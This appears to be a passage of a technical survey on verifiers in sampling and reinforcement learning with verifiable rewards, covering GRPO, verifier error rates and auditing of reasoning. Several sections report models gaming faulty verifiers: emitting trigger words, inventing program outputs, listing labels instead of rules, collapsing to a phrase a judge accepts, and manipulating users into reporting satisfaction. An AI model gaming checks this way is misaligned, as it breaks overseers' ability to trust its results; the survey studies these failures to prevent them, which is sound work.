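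Accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang and colleagues used many existing reward models to rank 32, 64 and 128 candidates. On GSM8K, accuracy with one small outcome reward model fell from 77.9% to 75.5% and then to 73.4%. On MATH-500, accuracy with a 70-billion-parameter outcome reward model stayed within two points throughout. Accuracy with their own verifier rose by 5.2 points and was still rising at 128 candidates. A scorer's accuracy can also vary by subject. Iyengar found that one combined score picked a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for language model judges. On GPQA, the same score picked a correct answer for about 43% of problems, fewer than a single call to a judge did.

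Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, drawn from eight language models. On GPQA, the extra verdicts raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. On MATH-500, they changed it by at most 0.3 points, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

A verifier can do more damage when it is used earlier, while the model is still writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a search that generates several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues only the best. They compared its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, with that of independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. On MATH, with a verifier trained on outcomes, the search was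 ahead when each method produced one solution, but independent sampling overtook it at four and led by about 20 points at 32. Because coverage counts any correct solution, the search had lost the correct answers before any final choice. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search at some step discarded every partial solution it had that could have led to the correct answer. The damage was worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search is supposed to be most useful.

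### Programs that pass weak tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the use of unit tests to filter programs that models wrote for HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered the programs with the benchmarks' original tests, then used the EvalPlus tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models.

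Iyengar reports the seemingly opposite result that the original tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs from stronger models, 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both results can be true because precision also depends on p. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and accept wrong ones at these rates, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Then about 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, and about 97% of the strong model's. In this example, even with unlimited samples, the weak model's 88% is below the 90% that the strong model gets with one attempt and no tests. Stroebl and colleagues found real pairs of models like this.

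They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed amount, and returning no program earned 0. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero.

Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and accepted answers to hard problems are more often wrong. With the filter from the table, if half of the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.02, a candidate accepted on the first attempt is correct 53% of the time. The figure falls to 51% if the first acceptance comes on the second attempt, 48% if it comes on the third, and 32% if it comes on the tenth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should return an answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct, so it should give up after two attempts.

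### Where repeated sampling keeps paying

All these limits come from false positives. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, even if the check rejects most correct answers. Suppose each sample has a 2% chance of being correct and such a check accepts only one correct answer in ten. About 1,500 samples then give a 95% chance that the check accepts at least one correct answer.

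Proof checkers come closest to this ideal. Brown and colleagues had models prove competition problems that already had Lean statements, which avoids the risk of mistranslation. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did in one attempt.

They also report that on real software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. Sampling can also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39.

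The software result shows what sampling could achieve with a very good test suite, and a developer should not expect to match it. An issue counted as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, which a developer fixing a new bug would not have. More attempts also make it more likely that a model will produce a wrong patch that passes those tests.

### What selection does to the reasoning

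Suppose two solutions simplify 16/64. Solution A divides both numbers by 16, and solution B crosses out the sixes. Both give 1/4, so a vote counts them as two votes for the same answer, and a filter that checks the answer accepts both. A reward model trained on answer checks may have learned to score B's method lower, but only because it gives B's answer a lower probability of being correct. As the model gets better at recognizing correct answers, the gap between the two scores should shrink.

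Some scorers don't receive the reasoning. Montgomery and colleagues delete the reasoning trace from each candidate and score only the text that follows, both in training and in use.

Heavy sampling can also favour flawed reasoning on problems too hard for the model. Suppose a model finds a valid solution once in 1,000 attempts and guesses the right answer once in 100. With 100 samples, coverage is about 67%, but on average ten out of every eleven candidates with the right answer are guesses.

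Lucky guesses probably explain one of the stranger results of Brown and colleagues. Pythia-160M, a very small model, got 0.27% of MATH problems right with one attempt, but at least one of its 10,000 attempts was right on 57% of them. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which a model can hit by chance. On competitive programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to be a whole working program, every Pythia model scored zero with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suggest instead that the Pythia models scored zero because they saw less code in training.

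Voting rests on the idea that different lines of reasoning are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer. But the vote compares only final answers, so ten traces that reached 1/4 by crossing out the same digit count as much as ten that reached it by different routes. Voting also doesn't determine which trace to show a user. A system that picks one at random from the winning group may present B as the explanation. A developer who wants to show a sound explanation has to choose the trace separately, for example by using a process reward model to rank the traces that reached the winning answer.

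### Choosing a method and a number of samples

What is available largely determines where to start.

| Available | Start with | Stop sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that can be compared | Majority vote | When the vote settles, usually within a few dozen samples |
| Comparable answers and a reward model | Weighted vote or cluster reranking | When accuracy on labelled problems levels off |
| A reward model, but answers that rarely match | Best-of-N | Before accuracy on labelled problems starts to fall |
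| A check with almost no false positives | Filter | At the first acceptance, or when the budget runs out |
| A check that accepts some wrong answers | Filter, then vote or score among those accepted | After a few attempts if wrong answers are costly |

A small trial on problems with known answers can help choose the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking. Iyengar used such trials, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem, and the resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best available choice on new problems. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Adding more problems to a trial is better than taking more samples of each. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for estimating average accuracy, even 10,000 answers to one problem give only about as much information as two answers to different problems.

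The first comparison to make is between the accuracy of the majority vote and coverage, the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026) made this comparison in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* for three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time and coverage was 87.7%, so a perfect selector would have gained about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer only 43% of the time. If the gap between vote accuracy and coverage is small, a better selector would help little, and the developer needs better candidates.

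If the gap is large, the next step is to test the selector on problems that have both correct and wrong candidates, since its choice makes no difference on the others. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results this way. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a learned selector choosing from 32 samples was wrong on 3.1% of these problems, compared with 24.7% for majority vote.

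A single pool of M samples per problem is enough to plot accuracy against N. The developer repeatedly draws N candidates from the pool, applies the method and averages the results. Coverage has an exact formula. If c of the M samples for a problem are correct, the chance that a random N of them include a correct one is 1 − C(M − c, N)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, with 2 correct samples out of 64, coverage at N = 16 is 44%. The curve should extend to the largest N the developer plans to use, because the results of Dorner and colleagues rule out reliable extrapolation.

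The threshold for a filter should depend on the number of candidates. In Iyengar's example, a language model checks a software agent's patches. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected patch had no replacement. The best plan used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two and a stricter one with four or more. When candidates arrived one at a time in Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted candidate reduced computation by 5% to 25% with about the same accuracy.

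A developer who wants to improve on a vote can look for a different kind of evidence, such as programs that solve the problem. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs per problem and replaced the vote's answer only if at least six of them agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 problems and replaced no correct ones. Eight more written solutions from the same model hardly ever changed the result.

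The same money might also get better results from a stronger model. Ma and Zhang let a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote, which made the weaker model more accurate at some settings. But when the vote came from the weakest of their three models, ignoring its 16 answers and taking a vote among the stronger model's eight answers gave better results at every setting.

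## Using the check as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model to produce more of what the verifier accepts, whereas using the same verdicts to choose among candidate solutions leaves the model unchanged. If a verdict is wrong, RLVR can train the model to repeat the mistake on other problems.

RLVR is usually done with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In that work, DeepSeek scored outputs with a trained reward model. It later combined GRPO with simple rule-based checks to train DeepSeek-R1. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now rely on this kind of training.

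### One update, step by step

For each problem, GRPO works as follows.

1. Sample a group of outputs from the policy. DeepSeek originally used 64 per problem, and later experiments often use 4 or 8.
2. Run the verifier on each output. The reward is usually 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
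5. Give that advantage to every token in the output. Then adjust the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

Two safeguards often limit the last step. *Clipping* stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%. A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model.

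Suppose the four solutions to "Write 16/64 as a fraction in lowest terms" form one group, and the verifier is the numerical checker from the first section. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Solution | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16, answers 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| B: crosses out the sixes, answers 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
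| C: divides by 8, answers 2/8 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| D: divides by 16, answers "one quarter" | 0 | −0.75 | −1.73 |

The update gives every step in a response the same credit. C's division by 8 is valid and stopping there is a mistake, but both receive +0.58. The checker rejected D only because it can't parse words, but D's sound division receives −1.73 along with the words.

B is reinforced as strongly as A. Its method even gets a higher total advantage in this group, because dividing by 16 appears in both A and D, whose advantages add up to −1.15. A better checker would accept D and reject C, giving A, B and D +0.58 each and C −1.73, but B would still be reinforced as strongly as A. A checker of final answers can distinguish the two methods only on other problems, such as 12/24.

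DeepSeek also tried scoring each step with a process reward model. A token's advantage was then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. This worked better than scoring only the outcome.

### Groups with nothing to compare

If the verifier accepts every output in a group, or rejects every one, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group contains both accepted and rejected outputs as 1 − μ^N − (1 − μ)^N, where μ is the policy's chance of success and N is the group size. With eight outputs, this is 99% for a problem the policy solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems of medium difficulty.

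Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in lopsided groups. If the verifier accepts seven outputs out of eight, the rejected one gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 in an evenly split group. A wrong rejection therefore does particular harm on an easy problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a proposal to drop the division. However, this would weaken the signal from hard problems, where the policy could learn a lot from a few correct answers among many wrong ones.

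Even a group with mixed rewards may contain no sound solution, meaning a right answer reached by valid reasoning. Suppose the policy gets the right answer half the time, but only 5% of all its outputs are sound. By a second formula from Plyusov and colleagues, about 66% of groups of eight have mixed rewards and no sound solution, so the update reinforces only right answers reached by flawed reasoning. With groups of 32, the figure falls to 19%.

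Plyusov and colleagues focused on rare correct solutions of any kind, not only those with sound reasoning. On the AIME 2025 competition, they found that training with groups of eight instead of two raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered coverage with 256 attempts. They then raised a 7-billion-parameter model's coverage on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% by giving less weight to problems that the policy mostly solved.

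### When errors are random

Let f and n again be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates, and suppose its errors are random, so that their chance depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct output then earns 1 − n on average and an incorrect one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − n

Subtracting the group mean removes the reward that all outputs share, so the policy learns from J times the signal that a perfect verifier would give. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the signal again but never changes its sign.

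Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive that over a long training run, incorrect answers die out if J is positive, though more slowly when J is small. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, it gets steadily worse. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped rewards at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

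| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. The evidence is weaker that random errors affect only the speed of learning, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy ones were still behind. In the same theory, a KL penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J, so longer training would not close the gap. The drop at −0.1 is surprisingly large. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model wrote longer outputs as it got worse, and that the training software gave a zero reward to any output over the length limit, which lowered J further.

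At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The division by the standard deviation may explain this. With groups of eight and a policy that is right 12.8% of the time on every problem, a correct program's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by 0.75 on average if all the errors are false negatives, and by 0.60 if they are all false positives. For a policy that is right 87.2% of the time, the two figures swap. Which error is worse may therefore depend on how hard the problems are for the policy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on grade-school mathematics in which false negatives did more harm.

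Some models tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slow learning at worst.

### When the policy can learn to cause the errors

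The main finding of Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies is that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to produce cause either a plateau, in which true accuracy stalls while the reward rises, or a collapse. A value of J measured before training doesn't predict these failures, because the false positive rate rises as the policy changes.

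The clearest evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can compute exactly, and built particular faults into the verifier. With an accurate verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed training but had little effect on final performance. False negatives that depended on the output's format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format that caused them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its outputs with repeated English words, which the language detector misclassified.

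False positives were much worse. One verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin its outputs with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and then make up the result of running it. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate verifier.

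Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by *conditional advantage*, their term for the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. If it is negative, those outputs are worse than average, and rewarding them trains the policy to do worse. A common trigger led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative, and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded away, because the policy could get more reward by answering the sums correctly.

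A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce less accurate models. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one on either side, and the accuracy of the models trained with it levelled off. Another accepted such answers on only one side. It made fewer errors at the start of training, but its models ended up less accurate, probably because they had learned to err on that side.

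Replacing the faulty verifier with an accurate one on every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required the accurate verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

Similar failures happen with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the output gave each example its correct label. A model could pass by listing the labels without finding any rule, and one trained model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. From about step 250, the reward kept rising while the score from a stricter check stalled. Training on a stricter check that closed the loophole kept the reward and the stricter score from diverging.

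Language models acting as judges are vulnerable too. In one run, 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted as correct. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can still fail in training. Gupta and Joshi report that a trained judge in the study by Huang's team had recovered many correct answers that rules missed, but was accepting wrong ones by about step 450.

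Errors that the policy can't exploit do limited damage. The weak MBPP tests described in an earlier section inflated the training reward but barely changed accuracy on new problems. Wrong reference answers do reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang found that it fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting false negatives brings modest gains. *TinyV*, which rechecks answers that a rule has rejected, added 2.6 to 2.8 points. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

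Most of this evidence comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Training can raise the reward while lowering the share of outputs that are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls the share of outputs that the verifier accepts p, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong q. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, the share of all outputs that are correct is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 60% to 80%, but q also rises, from 10% to 40%. The reward then goes up by a third, while the share of correct outputs falls from 54% to 48%.

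Correctness falls whenever the loss from a rising q outweighs the gain from a rising p. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The change in q also depends on whether the updates that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors. If these updates favour correct answers strongly enough, q falls. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness rose along with the reward when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when q started at 50%.

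No analysis of the training data alone can reliably reveal this. For example, solution C's answer of 2/8 is wrong if the exercise requires lowest terms and correct otherwise, but the numerical checker gives it a reward of 1 either way. The outputs, rewards and updates would be identical, so any analysis of these alone would give the same result in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. The proof also applies if "correct" means "reached by sound reasoning", since solutions A and B earn the same reward.

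Information from outside the verifier breaks the deadlock. Moya and colleagues propose *audits*, which take some of the accepted outputs and determine whether each is correct. They use the results to make the errors found less likely, and adjust the update so that it doesn't slow the growth in total acceptance. If acceptance keeps growing while accepted errors become rarer, correct answers must be becoming more common.

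One test of the method used a small model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted output during training raised the share of correct outputs to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

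These figures are striking, but the test was favourable. The team had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were accepted errors, which left many errors to correct, and the audits were always right. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that audits cover every accepted error. Human auditing on this scale would be impractical in a large training run. If the verifier had accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs, auditing a quarter of those would have taken about 660,000 judgements. In some fields, a slower but more accurate program could do the auditing instead.

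### Rewarding the decision without the reasons

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how an outcome reward affects a model's stated reasons, using a task where a program can calculate the right reasons exactly. The model had to say whether a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and which features of the request determined that result. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can identify these features by trying every combination.

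Before any training, they gave several verifiers pairs of explanations and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse explanation, counting a tie as half. A verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision had an error of 0.504, no better than tossing a coin, because both explanations in a pair usually came with the right decision. In the same way, A and B both come with the answer 1/4.

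A 4-billion-parameter model was then trained for 150 steps with each verifier. Before training, its reasons scored 0.731 for quality, where the maximum is 1.

| What the reward checks | Quality of reasons after training | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons, exactly (two runs) | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| The decision only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision (two runs) | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

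With the decision-only reward, almost every output was right from the start, so nearly every group had identical rewards and the model stopped learning. The small fall in quality is within the margin of error. A harder task would have given the model more to learn from, but the reward still wouldn't have trained it to give better reasons.

The verifier that tested whether the cited features were sufficient did more harm. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so the model learned to cite about eight when only three mattered. Arunkumar and colleagues call this kind of verifier *optimistic* because it scores explanations above their true quality. A partial check of the reasoning can therefore be worse than none. Verifiers that gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm.

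The team found the same pattern when it repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, but the harm from the optimistic verifier fell from about 0.22 to between 0.02 and 0.10. The results cover only one kind of task and no model above 4 billion parameters. The preliminary test is still useful elsewhere because it requires no training, only some pairs of outputs of known quality.

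### Random rewards that raised scores

A reward assigned by coin toss has a J of zero, so by the formula it should not improve a model. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

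Clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, is one possible explanation for why random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math's performance in mathematics. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping only blocks updates that would push its probability below 0.72. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already favours. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

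Another possible explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

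The remaining explanation is the model's strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that the effect of clipping was too small to account for the gains, which also appeared in models outside the Qwen family.

Newer experiments suggest that none of these explanations is complete. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. They also trained two versions of one OLMo model on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The versions came from just before and just after the model began a stage of training on more carefully chosen text. With one set of outputs, the later version gained 4.5 points on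 average and the earlier one 0.6. With a second set, the average gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Since the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was identical for both versions, the difference must come from the models.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. They conclude that a model can have abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, and that even random updates sometimes bring them out.

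The largest of these gains come from the best of 16 or 32 runs, and most runs gained far less. Picking the best run also requires the correct answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards leave out. The averages across runs are better evidence, and they still show a gain that the J formula doesn't predict.

Higher scores after training don't prove that the model learned anything from the verifier. A developer can test for this by repeating the run with random rewards, preferably on more than one family of models and with test problems written after those models were trained.

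### What to log during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend recording the verifier's version and settings and measuring its false positive and false negative rates separately on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Several other records help researchers spot a problem in time to stop the run.

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Correctness of a random sample of accepted outputs, judged by a person or a better check | It falls while the reward rises |
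| Correctness of a random sample of rejected outputs | More of them turn out to be correct |
| Share of groups in which every output has the same reward | It approaches 100% |
| Empty outputs, outputs cut off at the length limit and missing verdicts, counted separately | Any of them rises suddenly |
| Length, language and most common phrases of accepted outputs | One pattern spreads quickly |
| Accuracy with one attempt and coverage with many | Coverage falls while accuracy rises |

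A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. Detecting a change in that rate requires larger samples. Noticing a rise from 5% to 10% with reasonable confidence takes about 430 outputs from each point in training.

Gupta and Joshi also advise repeating the run with several random seeds and reporting the last checkpoint as well as the best one, since a run can peak and then collapse. They warn against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign that training is healthy. The log should keep some complete outputs from every stage, because no one can recover the reasoning from rewards and final answers alone.

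## Auditing the reasoning behind accepted answers

Anyone who wants to rely on a model's reasoning as well as its answers has to find out whether the trace is valid and whether it produced the answer. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Solution B, which turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, has an invalid trace, but the model may have got its answer that way. Solution A validly divides both numbers by 16, but if 16/64 appeared often in the model's training data, the model could have arrived at 1/4 before writing anything. A person can judge validity by reading the trace, but has to run an experiment on the model to find out whether the trace produced the answer.

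### Correct answers to school problems

Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. For each method, they took 200 problems that the model had answered correctly and asked two people to mark the first major mistake in the reasoning, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false or had to be undone to reach the right solution.

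"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" reports as its headline result that flawed reasoning among correct answers fell from 14.0% to 3.4%, but no single change in training caused that fall. The 14.0% comes from other researchers' work on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from the paper's own 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on human-written solutions and then on solutions that an outcome reward model had scored highly. The same reward model also helped choose each final answer. Because the two figures differ in both model and method, comparisons within the experiment are more informative.

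| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Flawed reasoning among correct answers (range) | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6%) | 20.2% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
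| Reward model's scores only | Reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions, then reward model's scores | Reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |

In the first two rows, the models got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on final answers had flawed reasoning far more often. The team didn't grade that model's reasoning before this training, so the table doesn't show that the training made it worse. The second and third rows do give a before and after, but the change is too small to mean anything.

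The low end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters marked as flawed, and the high end counts those that either rater marked. In the first row, the raters disagreed on about 24% of the solutions, so the average of 19.8% is a rough estimate.

The reward model reduced flawed reasoning the most, although its training labels came only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, compared with 77% for labels based on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that mathematics may be a favourable case, because an invalid step seldom leads to the right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can help a model get a good result, as when it manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

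Some of the flaws are minor. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The method is right, although the explanation is unsuitable for teaching a pupil.

### Harder problems and more candidates

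Flawed reasoning becomes more common as problems get harder. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people grade solutions by Llama and Qwen-Math models to competition problems. (Their "false positive" is a correct answer with flawed reasoning.) The graders looked for four kinds of flaw:

- a jump over essential steps, such as giving the answer to an AIME problem with no calculation
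- a logical error, such as assuming values for a function without justification
- a miscalculation, such as putting ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at about 3.32, when it is about 3.85
- a misunderstanding of a concept or of the problem.

The assessment of reasoning ignored small slips that didn't affect the answer. The general-purpose Llama models had flawed reasoning more often than the Qwen models trained for mathematics, mainly because they skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. A skipped step leaves out evidence but doesn't make a false claim, so part of the difference may lie in how fully the models wrote out their work.

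Accuracy rose when a reward model chose among more solutions, up to 256, but a gap remained between the score for answers alone and the score that also required sound reasoning. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution reaches the correct answer, overstated ability the most because a single lucky solution is enough to count. Wang and colleagues didn't test models that write long reasoning traces, so their results may not apply to current models.

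### From final answers to proofs

In spring 2025, models that rivalled top human contestants on AIME, where only the final answer counts, did badly when they had to write proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each model attempted each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), and seven models scored below 5%. Nearly all the solutions included a claim of success.

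Some mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers. Models found a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it held in general, which often works when only the final answer is checked. Many also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't ask for one. One model correctly found that every even number satisfied the conditions, then boxed the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing to reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this by comparing models trained in different ways.

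USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so requiring a proof may not explain the whole drop in scores. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, using problems from contests that score only the final answer. Experts judged whether solutions with correct answers were also valid proofs. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Roughly three in ten of o3's correct answers, if not more, therefore lacked a valid proof. This difference between the models didn't show in their final-answer scores, which were similar.

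These figures are already old. According to Enterprise DNA, the evaluation platform MathArena gave GPT-5.4 a score of 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO, with three leading models as the jury. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42. A model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks at the IMO in July 2026 (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026), as did a system from Huawei (ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas*, 2026). The best models can now write excellent olympiad proofs, but these scores don't measure how often their reasoning is flawed on problems where only the answer counts.

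### DeepSeek's case against rewarding answers alone

DeepSeek's R1 model had shown how much rewards for final answers could achieve, but in late 2025 the company argued that such rewards were not enough. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that correct answers can come from flawed reasoning and that many mathematical tasks, such as proving a theorem, have no final answer to check. They add that models trained with these rewards are poor judges of proofs and often accept ones with obvious flaws.

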